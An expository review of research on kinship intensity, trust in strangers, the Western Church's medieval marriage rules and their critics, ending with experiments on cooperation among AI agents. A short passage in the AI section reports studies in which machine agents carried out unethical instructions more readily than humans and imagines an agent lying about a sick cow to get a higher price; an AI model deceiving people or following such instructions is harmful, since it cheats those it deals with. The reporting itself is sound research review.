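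Enke has some evidence against this. The link between kinship tightness and the trust gap hardly changed when he adjusted for how many levels of government a population historically had above the village, though that number does not measure whether officials were honest or judges fair. Ethnographers' accounts of a smaller set of preindustrial societies also suggest that parents taught their children less trust where kinship was tight, long before today's differences in wealth.

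Comparisons within one country are more informative because everyone there has the same national laws. Among 92 Italian provinces, cousin marriage alone accounts for about a third of the variation in blood donations. Schulz and colleagues estimate that a province with twice the rate of cousin marriage collects about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 28. The link held after they adjusted for schooling and for the borders of the old kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between north and south.

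A survey of more than 30,000 Italians found a similar pattern in how people handle money. In the provinces with the most cousin marriage, under 30 percent of households use cheques and households keep about 40 percent of their wealth in cash. In provinces with almost no cousin marriage, over 60 percent use cheques and households keep under 15 percent of their wealth in cash. People in provinces with more cousin marriage also borrow more from family and friends. These differences generally remained after adjustments for income, wealth and education. Still, local banks and courts may work better in some provinces than in others, and it makes sense to keep cash where banks are unreliable.

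Enke compared 111 ethnic groups within 41 countries. The gap between trust in insiders and trust in outsiders was about half a standard deviation wider among people from groups with tighter kinship. Yet these people were just as likely as others to say that "most people" can be trusted. Some of them may have been thinking of their neighbours when they answered. Surveys that include only the "most people" question could therefore miss much of what the kinship account predicts.

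### Children of immigrants

If upbringing matters, as the second step of the argument claims, people raised in the same country should differ in how much they trust strangers depending on where their parents came from. For example, two women born and raised in Belgium might have mothers from different countries, one with strong clans and the other with weak ones. The daughters have lived under the same laws, used the same currency and probably attended similar schools, so these cannot explain a difference in their trust.

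Schulz and colleagues made this comparison among about 15,000 adult children of immigrants across Europe. When kinship intensity in the mother's country was one standard deviation higher, trust in people generally was 0.10 standard deviations lower on average. Belief that most people will treat you fairly and individualism were each 0.08 standard deviations lower, and conformity was 0.12 standard deviations higher. These differences are small. A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

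A mother from a poor or badly governed country may also pass on other reasons for distrust, such as stories about corrupt officials. To separate these from kinship, the researchers compared people whose families came from the same country but from ethnic groups with different kinship systems, using the language spoken at home to identify each person's group. With more intensive kinship, trust was lower by 7 percent of a standard deviation and expected fairness by 11 percent, about as much as before. With only 3,300 people, though, neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

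The main results held after adjusting for whether respondents felt discriminated against, another possible reason for low trust. They were also similar, though less certain, among families from countries with almost no history under the medieval Western Church, so the pattern is more than a difference between Europeans and everyone else.

This comparison is the best evidence that families pass something on, but it does not isolate kinship from everything else an ethnic group teaches its children. It also concerns what people expect of strangers, which may differ from how they treat strangers.

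### Shame, revenge and accidents

Societies with tight kinship may also enforce norms differently from those with loose kinship. In Enke's data, people in societies with tighter kinship put more weight on loyalty to the group and less on rights and fairness for everyone. They more often took revenge when they were wronged themselves, but were less willing to punish someone who had wronged another person.

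People in countries with tighter kinship also searched Google more often for "shame" relative to "guilt", and described shame as the more intense and lasting feeling. Shame depends on what others know, but people can feel guilty about an offence nobody has discovered. A group whose members see one another every day can rely on shame, but shame would not stop a student from lying about a die roll that only he has seen.

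Enke presents all this as a set of traits that developed together and does not claim that kinship caused the rest. Enke goes further in a later article for general readers (Enke 2025, *Reconnecting Morality with Political Economy*), writing that reliance on cooperation within extended families "leads to particularist moral values". The data do not support so firm a causal claim.

Curtin and colleagues looked at how people judge accidents. In many societies a killer's intentions made little difference to the penalty. Among the Suku of the Congo, a killing called for a payment of two slaves whether it was murder or an accident. Curtin and colleagues suggest that such rules can keep the peace between kin groups by giving them less to fight about. If the penalty depended on intent and a man from one clan killed a man from another, his relatives would insist that it was an accident, the victim's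 relatives would insist that it was murder, and every possible judge would be an ally of one side.

They also suggest that a person's intentions are less useful for predicting his behavior when people already know him through his relatives. In a dense network, even a man inclined to steal won't do so if his family and the other person's family depend on each other. Someone choosing a partner among strangers has no such assurance and must guess each one's intentions.

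To test the link with kinship, the team used data from 321 people in ten societies, from Los Angeles to Hadza camps, who had judged short stories about harm. In one version of a story, a man steals a bag, and in another he takes it because he thinks it is his own. In a society with average kinship intensity, people judged the theft 0.94 standard deviations more harshly than the mistake. The estimated difference was 1.47 standard deviations where kinship intensity was one standard deviation below average, and 0.41 where it was one standard deviation above. The pattern was weaker for hitting someone and for poisoning a water supply, and uncertain for breaking a food taboo.

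In the stories about hitting, people across societies condemned a deliberate blow about equally, but those in societies with intensive kinship judged an accidental one more harshly.

The sample has only ten societies, and the two with the most intensive kinship, Yasawa in Fiji and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, are both in the Pacific. People in many Pacific societies hold that nobody can know another person's mind, and disapprove of guessing aloud. This custom could explain much of the pattern, although kinship may have helped produce the custom. A wider test by Curtin and colleagues gave little support for a link with kinship. They found enough ethnographic evidence to classify 38 societies, 16 of which clearly punished accidents as harshly as deliberate harm. Each standard deviation increase in kinship intensity was associated with 40 percent higher odds of such a rule, but the 95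 percent interval ran from 34 percent lower to more than three times as high.

### Weak kinship without generosity, and strong clans with wide trade

Weak kin groups do not seem to be enough to make people generous to strangers. The Hadza have less intensive kinship than the people of Yasawa or the Sursurunga, yet they gave less than either in the dictator game that Henrich and colleagues ran. Mobile foragers often have what anthropologists call extensive kinship, scattered ties like the !Kung gift partnerships. A forager with partners in a dozen distant camps has no powerful clan, but he also has little need of rules for people he knows nothing about. The fourth step of the argument therefore also requires that people regularly have to deal with strangers, which markets could bring about.

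Strong kin groups can also support large-scale cooperation. Suppose a Hillside clan has branches in four ports, and a merchant sends cloth to a clansman he has never met, 1,000 kilometres away. The clansman could keep the proceeds, but his father and brothers would hear of it and could punish him. The merchant can therefore trade over a long distance without trusting strangers in general. Arsi cattle traders similarly ask about a stranger's clan before they deal with him.

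Greif and Tabellini (2017), in *The clan and the corporation*, argue that over the last thousand years China developed cooperation through clans and Europe through corporations. These corporations included guilds, universities and self-governing cities, whose members did not have to be related. According to Fondazione Pirelli's description of a later book by Mokyr, Tabellini and Greif, both clans and corporations shared risks, provided education and worship, and settled disputes.

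Greif and Tabellini write in *Cultural and Institutional Bifurcation* that Chinese clans kept their members honest mainly through strong moral ties and reputation among relatives, while European cities relied more on outside enforcement, such as courts. Moral ties in the cities were weaker but extended beyond the family. Clan members who feel bound to one another need less policing, which gives the clan a reason to keep relying on loyalty.

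Relying on a clan limits a person's choice of trading partners. In a town of 1,000 people divided into 20 equal clans, each person has 49 fellow members, so clan loyalty covers only about 5 percent of the people they could trade with. Trading with the rest requires an agreement between clans or a court that treats both sides alike.

Anonymous games miss cooperation within clans, as they miss food sharing in camps, because players cannot ask whose relatives they are dealing with.

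## The Western Church's marriage rules as a cause of weaker kinship

By 1500, much of western Europe lived in small households that no clan controlled, while clans in China still organized trade, schooling and worship. Schulz and colleagues trace the difference to the Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church. In their account, its rules about marriage and the family broke up Europe's kin groups during the Middle Ages, and people who could no longer depend on relatives learned to deal with strangers. Henrich gives the full account in his 2020 book *The WEIRDest People in the World*. (WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic.) Historians and other scholars soon challenged the book, and Henrich replied to a set of commentaries in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022).

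For the story to hold, all of the following have to be true:

1. Before the Church's rules, Europeans lived in intensive kin groups, much like farming peoples elsewhere.
2. The Church got people to obey the rules.
3. The rules weakened kin groups.
4. People with weaker kin groups became more individualistic, and fairer and more trusting toward strangers.
5. These changes have lasted to the present.

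The surveys, blood donations and dice games described earlier are evidence about the link between weak kin ties and trust. The rest of the argument, including the claim that the Church's marriage rules weakened kinship, is historical, and historians dispute most of it.

### What the Church forbade

The Church expanded its marriage rules over more than 700 years. Around 305, a synod at Elvira in Spain barred a widower from marrying his dead wife's sister. Around 600, Pope Gregory I forbade marriage between first cousins, and in 874 a council at Douci banned marriage between third cousins and barred the children of such marriages from inheriting. Early in the second millennium, the ban reached sixth cousins. It also came to cover step-relatives, in-laws and godparents.

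Sixth cousins share ancestors who lived seven generations back, about 200 years ago. If every couple raises two children who do the same, a person has 4 first cousins, 16 second cousins, 64 third cousins and 4,096 sixth cousins. The total from first to sixth cousins is 5,460, about half of them of the opposite sex. In a real village, where families had intermarried for centuries, the total would be smaller because the same neighbour might be a cousin several times over, but a person could still be barred from marrying nearly everyone in the village.

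Other rules removed other supports of the kin group.

| Rule | What a kin group lost |
|---|---|
| No marriage between cousins | A way for related families to renew their alliance and keep land together |
| No marriage to a brother's widow or a dead wife's sister | A way to continue an alliance after a death |
| No second wives or concubines | Extra heirs, and ties to several wives' families |
| No legal adoption | An heir for a childless couple |
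| Consent of both bride and groom | The elders' power to arrange marriages |
| Separate households for new couples | Daily control over married sons |

A lineage that passes from father to son ends when a man has no son. A couple who raise two children have a 1 in 4 chance of having only girls. Such a couple might once have adopted a nephew, or the husband might have taken a second wife. Schulz and colleagues write that without these remedies, many lineages died out for lack of legitimate heirs.

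People still needed protection, work and help in hard times. According to Henrich's book, they found these first in monasteries and later in guilds, self-governing towns and universities. Greif and Tabellini contrast these later corporations with Chinese clans. A guild that takes in weavers from many families needs rules that apply to every member, and it competes for members with other guilds and towns.

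The Church and its allies may have meant to loosen kin groups, but nobody planned the individualism that followed. Root (2020), in *The WEIRDest People in the World*, a review of Henrich's book of the same name, notes that Henrich repeatedly calls the later effects accidental and suggests that the Church was competing with tribes and clans for people's loyalty. The anthropologist Jack Goody proposed a financial motive, since people without heirs might leave their land to the Church. Some churchmen also wanted to widen social ties. Schulz (2022), in *Kin networks and institutional development*, points out that the theologian Augustine argued in the early fifth century that marrying outside the kin group would "bind social life more effectively". Root adds that the emperor Charlemagne, who ruled much of western Europe around 800, wanted regional aristocrats to marry out because this would weaken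 their hold on their regions.

### Europe's families before the Church

Schulz and colleagues hold that most European peoples once had clans, cousin marriage, polygyny (one man having several wives) and land that kin groups owned in common. In the Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019), Schulz says there is good evidence that European kinship was much like kinship elsewhere. The historians Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall disagree, arguing in a 2020 piece for the American Historical Association that Goody and the *Science* team assumed more about pre-Christian kinship than anyone had shown.

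Written sources from the Roman Empire mostly describe rich and powerful men. In one of the 2022 commentaries, Sam Passmore and Joseph Watts cite a study of Roman tombstones by Brent Shaw and Richard Saller, who concluded that cousin marriage was rare. Romans took their family name from their father, so a man had the same family name as his father's brother's daughter, and few married couples on the tombstones shared a family name.

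Henrich drew the opposite conclusion from the same tombstones. He discarded 90 percent of the matching names as coincidences where Shaw and Saller had noted a very common name, such as Julius, and 10 percent elsewhere. He then multiplied the remaining matches by four, because only one of the four kinds of first cousin shares a man's family name. His estimates of cousin marriage range from 2.8 percent among foot soldiers in North Africa to 72 percent in Noricum, roughly modern Austria, with 25 percent in Spain and 28.8 percent in northern Italy.

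The estimates depend heavily on how many shared names are assumed to be coincidences. The 72 percent estimate for Noricum assumes 10 percent, which implies that 20 percent of couples shared a name (0.20 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.72). If 90 percent of those matches were coincidences, the estimate would fall to 8 percent. Freed slaves also took their former owner's family name, so two people from the same household could marry and share a name without being related. Although the tombstones are no longer evidence that cousin marriage was rare, they don't establish that it was common.

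Passmore and Watts also argue that monogamy was probably common in Europe long before the Church, citing genetic evidence and reconstructions from language family trees. Henrich replies that such reconstructions fail when customs spread between neighbours. When another researcher applied the method to religion, it wrongly indicated that Christianity existed thousands of years before Jesus. This is a strong objection to the reconstructions, but Henrich also cites a historian who regards monogamous marriage as a peculiarity of the ancient Greeks. If the Greeks were already monogamous, the Church did not introduce monogamy everywhere.

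Ancient DNA gives firmer support. Henrich cites studies of several pre-Christian farming communities in which men stayed where they were born, descent ran through fathers, and some men had several wives. But the same studies found that wives came from other communities. The Kinship Intensity Index counts marriage within the community as a sign of intensive kinship, so these communities would score low on this point.

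Some Europeans also had ties beyond their kin before the Church had much influence. According to Root, Germanic chiefs drew followers from many tribes, and a man's duty to his lord came before his duty to his relatives. Many Europeans probably lived in strong kin groups, but other loyalties already competed with kinship, and it is uncertain how strong these groups were compared with those in China or the Middle East.

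### Whether people obeyed

The American Historical Association article argues that the early medieval Church lacked the power to reshape families across a continent. No single body set the rules, and the records reveal little about how ordinary people married. Marriage between close relatives seems to have stayed widespread among nobles and royals, whose marriages are better documented. Broadstreet's *The Medieval Church and Western European Marriage Patterns* likewise points out that the case for the Church's influence relies mostly on laws, decrees and broad correlations. Villagers may not have followed the bishops' decrees.

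Henrich counts 88 times that the Church proclaimed its ban, continuing into the twentieth century. Root takes the repetition as a sign of a long struggle, and adds that early medieval bishops couldn't even keep their priests celibate. The count fits either side of the argument, because a Church that repeats a rule for centuries is still trying to get full obedience and hasn't got it.

Henrich grants that the Church was less strict with elite families than with peasants. If so, cousin marriages among nobles are weak evidence about whether villagers obeyed, since villagers had less power to defy a bishop and no money to buy his favour. From the eighth century, Frankish rulers also helped to enforce the rules, so obedience is more plausible in their lands than where the Church acted alone. Even there, few peasants could have known their ancestors of two centuries earlier, as a ban on marrying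 sixth cousins required. A ban on marrying first cousins was much easier to enforce, because everyone in a village knew who the first cousins were.

Words for relatives offer some evidence of ordinary people's habits. Henrich reports that early European languages had separate words for different kinds of uncle and cousin, as languages often do where kin groups are strong, and that many later dropped the distinctions. A language is 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to distinguish kinds of cousin for each century its speakers spent under the Church. English speakers also came to call a wife's sister a "sister-in-law", which Henrich connects to Church law, because it barred a man from marrying her just as it barred him from marrying his own sister. Among German dialects, only Yiddish, which Jews spoke, kept the older words for in-laws. This fits Henrich's account, but Jews often lived apart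 from their Christian neighbours, so Yiddish might have kept the old words for reasons unrelated to marriage rules.

### Centuries under the Church and cousin marriage

Schulz and colleagues counted how many years the ancestors of each country's people had spent under the Western Church before 1500, adjusting for later migration. If 60 percent of a country's people descend from populations with 900 years under the Church and the rest from populations with none, the country scores 0.6 × 900 = 540 years.

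An extra 500 years under the Western Church was associated with a Kinship Intensity Index 1.2 standard deviations lower and with 91 percent less cousin marriage. In a country where 20 percent of marriages are between cousins, that would mean a fall to 1.8 percent. Time under the Church accounts for 62 percent of the variation in cousin marriage between countries, but much of this overlaps with geography. Once the analysis includes latitude, ruggedness and two other features, adding time under the Church explains only about 20 percent more.

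Passmore and Watts object that shared history could produce this link. France, Spain and Italy all speak languages descended from Latin and spent centuries under the same Church, so they may share family customs that predate the Church's influence. When Passmore and Watts adjusted for how closely countries' languages are related, the drop in kinship intensity per century under the Church shrank from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.06 (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.10).

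Henrich answers that the adjustment removes part of the Church's effect. English rulers, for example, conquered Wales and Ireland and spread both their language and the Church's rules, so the Church's influence looks like a consequence of speaking English. This objection is reasonable, but conquerors also bring laws, landlords and taxes, any of which could weaken clans. The true effect probably lies between the estimates with and without the adjustment.

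Another objection is that clans may have weakened before the Church's marriage rules took hold. The country measure counts only years in which a Christian ruler had adopted those rules, and rulers may have adopted them more readily where clans were already weak. The Church may then have followed the change instead of starting it, or the two may have reinforced each other. Henrich agrees that they reinforced each other later, especially once towns and markets grew, but he wants to explain how the process began. He argues that markets and wealth cannot have started it, since Europe was then poorer and less urban than China or the Islamic world. This is a good reply to the claim that trade broke up the clans, but it doesn't rule out another early cause, such as loyalty to Germanic lords.

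Comparing regions within Europe provides a better test. Schulz and colleagues divided the continent into small cells and checked, for every half-century from 550 to 1500, whether each cell had a bishop's seat within 100 kilometres (two to three days' travel). This measure doesn't depend on whether a ruler had accepted the marriage rules. Across regions of Turkey, Spain, France and Italy, it accounts for about 77 percent of the variation in cousin marriage. Without Turkey, which was never under the Western Church, the figure falls to 41 percent. The link also holds within countries. In Italy, cousin marriage was rarer in the north, which Charlemagne's empire had ruled, than in the south and Sicily.

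The rates for Spain, France and Italy come from requests for the pope's permission to marry a cousin. Couples who married without asking aren't counted, so a region where people ignored the Church might appear to have few cousin marriages.

### Centuries under the Church and trust in strangers

If the whole chain holds, people whose ancestors spent longer under the Western Church should trust strangers more today. Across countries, centuries under the Western Church correlate at 0.63 with a scale that combines the 17 outcomes described earlier. An extra 500 years was associated with differences of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations in four of those outcomes: embeddedness, the importance of tradition, creativity, and the gap between trust in outsiders and trust in insiders.

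However, countries with a long history under the Western Church also tend to be rich and well governed. Henrich calls the comparison of countries the weakest line of evidence and prefers the comparisons within Europe.

There, Schulz and colleagues used survey answers from more than 200,000 people in 440 regions and compared only people in the same country. In regions that had spent a thousand more years near a bishop's seat, trust in people and expected fairness were each 0.12 standard deviations higher, individualism was 0.09 higher, and conformity was 0.15 lower. The researchers ran 40 models, with adjustments for Roman roads, medieval universities and monasteries, population in the year 500, and income and schooling today. All the results were in the predicted direction, and 34 were statistically significant. The pattern also appeared within the 191 regions of formerly socialist countries.

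These effects look tiny beside those for countries, partly because the units differ. For countries, a standard deviation measures the spread of national averages. For regions, it measures the spread of individual people, who differ far more than national averages do. Suppose a tenth of the variation among individuals lies between countries. One standard deviation among national averages then equals √0.1 = 0.32 standard deviations among individuals, and a thousand years under the Church goes with a difference of 0.5 to 0.7 on the individual scale. That is still about five times the difference between regions. People and customs move easily between regions of one country, which would shrink the differences between them, but much of the difference between countries may also come from something other than the Church.

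### The puzzle of the Eastern Church

The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, also banned some marriages, but it never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, and it adopted many of the other rules late and enforced them without much enthusiasm. If marriage rules are what mattered, centuries under the Eastern Church should have had weaker effects than centuries under the Western Church.

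Across countries, time under the Eastern Church had a correlation of 0.31 with the combined scale, about half the figure for the Western Church, and its links with individual outcomes disappeared after adjustment for geography. The pattern is different among the children of immigrants. The table gives the estimated difference, in standard deviations, for a thousand more years under each Church in the mother's country of origin.

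| Outcome | Western Church | Eastern Church |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | +0.24 | +0.35 |
| Conformity | −0.29 | −0.53 |
| Trust in people generally | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Expecting fair treatment | +0.16 | +0.02 |

For three of the four outcomes, the Eastern estimate is at least as large as the Western one, which the theory does not predict. The Eastern estimate for trust is uncertain, but those for individualism and conformity are not. Before adjusting for language, Passmore and Watts also found that a century under the Eastern Church was associated with kinship intensity 0.19 standard deviations lower, close to the 0.23 for the Western Church.

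Perhaps the marriage rules the two Churches shared had more effect than the ban on cousin marriage, or perhaps both Churches spread in places that were already different. Families who left Orthodox countries may also have been unusually independent. If any of these explanations is right, the Western Church's intense focus on cousin marriage, which sets western Europe apart in this account, explains less.

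Schulz and colleagues acknowledge other weak points. The spread of bishops' seats involved a good deal of chance, but the Church may have favoured some places and brought other changes with it, so the spread is not a decisive natural experiment. Their caution about adjusting for land suited to irrigation is also relevant, because irrigation requires neighbours to build and guard canals together, which could favour strong kin groups. Farming conditions may therefore account for some of the Church's apparent effect. They also tested how much of the link between the Church and people's attitudes ran through kinship. A substantial part did among immigrants' children, but the estimates for countries and European regions were too imprecise to tell.

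### Faster changes elsewhere

More recent cases can show whether religion changes family life. Henrich describes research by Augustin Bergeron in the Democratic Republic of Congo that compared people of the same ethnic group who lived in the same city but came from villages at different distances from old Christian missions. People from villages near a mission had weaker kin ties and different moral attitudes. Other research found that polygyny is less common today near former missions in Africa, and schooling does not appear to explain this. These studies are closer in time to the events they examine than any study of medieval Europe can be, and comparing people in the same city removes many rival explanations. But missionaries also brought medicine and contact with traders, and colonial governments often supported them.

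Joseph Smith changed marriage in the opposite direction from the Western Church when he introduced polygyny among American settlers in the nineteenth century, after reporting a message from God. Only Mormon settlers practised it. So a religious leader can change how people marry within a generation, at least in a small and committed community.

East Asia is harder for the theory to explain. In another of the 2022 commentaries, the sociologist Fenggang Yang points out that Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China adopted most of the same family rules in modern times, with or without Western religion. Their economies took off at about the same time as the rules changed, whereas Europe's took off centuries afterward. Copying may be quicker than inventing, since Japan could import company law and factories along with its new marriage law. Chinese clans also partly revived after the government tried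 to destroy them in the 1950s and burned their genealogies, which fits Henrich's view that old habits outlast the institutions that produced them.

Yang also questions the evidence from European regions. He judges that, in the charts relating cousin marriage to attitudes in Turkey, Italy, Spain and France, the line for trust would be flat without Turkey. The regressions by Schulz and colleagues partly address this objection. They compare regions within each country, and the results for trust, fairness and conformity all ran in the predicted direction, though not all were statistically significant.

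A measure that stops counting in 1500 misses the later spread of cousin marriage in the West. According to the American Historical Association article, many Protestant societies dropped the ban on cousin marriage, and such marriages became rampant in Europe between 1750 and 1850, when families used them to keep capital together. Charles Darwin married his first cousin in 1839. Some scholars think that up to a tenth of marriages among white Southerners before the American Civil War were between first or second cousins.

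A defender can reply that cousin marriage does less to strengthen kin ties where there are no clans and couples live on their own. The rates were also far lower than in some countries today, where Schulz notes that more than half of all marriages are between first or second cousins. Still, if trust in strangers survived a century of frequent cousin marriage among the wealthy, something besides the marriage rules must have been sustaining it by then, perhaps courts, markets or the habits of townspeople.

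Weak kin groups also did not make Europeans fair to all strangers. The historians, and the anthropologist Agustín Fuentes in his commentary on the book, object that the theory leaves out slavery and colonialism. Planters and slave traders came from societies with some of the weakest clans in the world, and many of them kept contracts with business partners they hardly knew while buying and selling other people.

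### What people lost with their kin groups

A kin group that controls its members also looks after them. When a farmer dies and leaves a widow with small children, many societies expect his brother to marry her, which keeps them on the family's land. The Church forbade such marriages and discouraged widows from marrying anyone else. A widow might get help from her own parents, if they were alive, or from a monastery.

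Childless couples could no longer adopt an heir who would also care for them in old age. Second wives and concubines lost their standing, and their children became illegitimate. The council at Douci punished the children of forbidden marriages for their parents' choice. Even a man who obeyed every rule had fewer relatives to call on after a bad harvest, because his marriage no longer strengthened his ties to the relatives he already had.

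Yang writes that people came to rely on the Church as their safety net. If so, the Church met a need that its own rules had helped create, and in some places people may have lost their kin group's help generations before there was a guild or town to replace it.

Some people who lost a kin group would not have wanted it back. A younger son could leave a household where his eldest brother gave the orders. Where priests insisted on consent, a daughter could refuse the cousin her father had chosen, though she might have to manage without her father's help.

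## Experiments on cooperation in groups that include AI agents

The dealings described so far were all between humans. Now one or both sides may be an AI agent, an AI system that acts over several steps on someone's behalf, for example by negotiating, buying or posting. Most agents in the experiments below run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, take written instructions (a prompt) and reply in words. The researchers put the rules of a game in the prompt and treat the reply as a move.

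Models behave differently in the same game, and companies replace them within months, so each result describes a particular model at a particular date. Most of the experiments also use fixed groups that play many rounds together, and only a few pair agents with partners they will not knowingly meet again.

### Three people and a player labelled AI

People might cooperate less in a group if they think one of its members is a machine. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested this with 236 people, who played a public goods game in groups of three people and one simple programmed bot. In each of ten rounds, every player got 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among the four players, so a player got back 0.375 tokens for each token they put in. After each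 round, everyone saw the group's total but not what each player had put in.

The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Depending on the group, the bot gave everything in every round, gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the round before.

People gave almost the same amount under both labels. Those in groups with a member labeled "AI" gave 0.4 tokens less on average, with a 90 percent interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label is smaller than 5 tokens, though they had not preregistered this test. Under both labels, people gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, and contributions gradually fell from 40–50 tokens at the start to 30–40 at the end.

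That interval probably understates the uncertainty. The analysis treats participants as independent, but the three people in each group were reacting to the same totals, and there were only about 80 groups. Forty-four participants also doubted what the researchers had told them about their group. Excluding them made the estimate less precise but did not reveal an effect.

The label also had little chance to matter, because nobody could tell which tokens came from the "AI". Even the bot's strategy made no clear difference to what people gave, although one bot gave 100 tokens every round and another gave none.

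People seem to treat machines differently from people when they know which they are dealing with. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, from 2022, describes a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present. It also describes a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. This gap in cooperation closed only when players could both reward and punish one another.

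Bots can also improve cooperation among people. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which a few bots that acted at random helped people coordinate across a network, and others in which players who always cooperated sustained cooperation among more selfish people.

The game that Mutzner and colleagues used is weak evidence about large anonymous groups. They hid individual contributions to imitate large-scale collective action, but the same four players stayed together for ten rounds. If one player gave 40 more tokens, the total rose by 10 percent of its 400-token maximum, and the others could see the change and respond. In a group of 4,000, the same 40 tokens would be 0.01 percent of the maximum, and nobody would notice. People were the majority in every group in the experiment, which may be why the result differs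 from that of Makovi and colleagues.

### People who deal through an agent

People can also use an agent to deal with other people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machine agents to do tasks in which cheating was profitable. People asked for more cheating when they did not have to tell the machine exactly what to do. They could instead set a general goal or supply training examples, according to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), which summarizes the experiments. Machines were also much more willing than human go-betweens to carry out fully unethical instructions.

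A cattle seller, for example, might be unwilling to say that a sick cow is healthy, or to order anyone else to say it, but willing to tell an AI agent to get the highest price it can. The agent may then lie without the seller having to decide that it should. A human go-between might have refused to lie.

Delegation can make people behave better as well as worse. The 2022 study found that it made them more cooperative in a collective-risk game, in which everyone may lose their money unless the group contributes enough. One possible reason is that the person who delegates also risks the shared loss, whereas the profit from cheating comes at someone else's expense.

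Secretly delegating decisions to AI may do less harm than people fear. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports a 2025 experiment in which participants who could secretly hand their decisions to a language model did so about 41 percent of the time. The decisions of people who did not know whether they faced a person or the model scored 0.71 on an index of payoffs, compared with 0.69 for people who knew they faced a person, although the researchers had expected the uncertainty to lower the score.

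### Agents that never meet the same partner twice

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes the closest experiment to a society of strangers. It used groups of 12 agents, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of the agents could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount given. Agents took turns giving and receiving for 12 rounds and never met the same partner twice, so they could not repay a favour directly. But each giver saw what its partner had last given, and what the recipient of that gift had given before that, going back at most three rounds.

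The possible gains were large. If every giver hands over everything, the agents that receive in the first round end it with 30 units. In each later round, the agents holding units give them all away, and the recipients get twice that amount. After 12 rounds, half of the agents have 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units and half have none, for an average of 30,720.

After each game, the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models. In a second version of the game, givers could also give up units to destroy twice as many of their partner's.

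| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average donation per generation, best run | +4.35% | +1.23% | −1.65% |
| Meetings in which the giver punished | 0.06% | 14.29% | 1.65% |
| Effect of allowing punishment on average resources | Rose | Fell sharply | Little change |

Averaged across runs, only the Claude groups became reliably richer over the generations, though they failed to do so in two of five runs. First-generation donations averaged 44 and 47 percent in those two runs, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the other three. Cooperation may require a minimum level of early generosity, but five runs are too few to establish this.

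GPT-4o agents grew less generous over the generations, even though they saw a partner's record in every round but the first. The simplest model of reputation requires that information in only a fraction c/b of rounds, which is 1/2 here. One GPT-4o strategy from the tenth generation started with a donation of 6 percent, while a Claude strategy from the same generation started with 62 percent.

Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that selection may not explain the improvement. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so donations could have risen simply because Claude tends to make advice more generous when rewriting it. Each group also consisted of 12 copies of one model, but agents in a real market would come from several companies.

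Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how agents settle on a shared convention. In groups of 24, random pairs of agents each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings and did not know it belonged to a larger group. Every group converged on a single letter, whether its agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or on one of three versions of Meta's Llama. This is evidence about conventions more than fairness, because both players gain by matching, so neither has a reason to cheat.

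Groups could also develop a preference that no agent had at the start. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only between the letters Q and M, they chose M 50.8 percent of the time at their first meeting. By the third, they chose it about 56 percent of the time, because agents responded differently to the same history of successes and failures depending on which letter was involved. Once groups had agreed on a letter, the researchers planted agents that always used a different one. The share of the group needed to change the convention depended on the model and on which letter the group was using. It was 2 percent (one agent in 48) in one case and 67 percent in another.

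Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have been repeating what they had learned from published research. When Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules, most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models they tested all interpreted the game as having a single partner. An agent that stuck to its first successful letter would prevent the group from agreeing, since different pairs succeed with different letters. Knowledge of the game also would not explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn a convention. The reply is persuasive about this game, but it adds that in informal trials in early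 2024, most models cited published research as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. A fair offer from a language model in such a game may therefore reveal little about how it would treat a stranger elsewhere.

### Agents that share a fishery

Researchers can make memorized answers less useful by withholding the payoffs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented in May 2026, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had agents fish from a shared lake without telling them how their choices would affect their later income. Each agent decided how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount, and could give up some of its own wealth to punish another agent. Agents also saw how some of the others were doing and voted each round on a rule for the group. The groups were fixed, so the results concern neighbours who share a resource, not strangers.

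Between rounds, the fish grew back by r × R × (1 − R/K), where R is the number left after fishing, K is the most the lake can hold, and r is the growth rate. If a lake that can hold 1,000 fish has 500 left, 50 grow back when r is 0.2 and 150 when r is 0.6. Agents will empty the lake if they keep taking more than grows back, but will starve if they take too little. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

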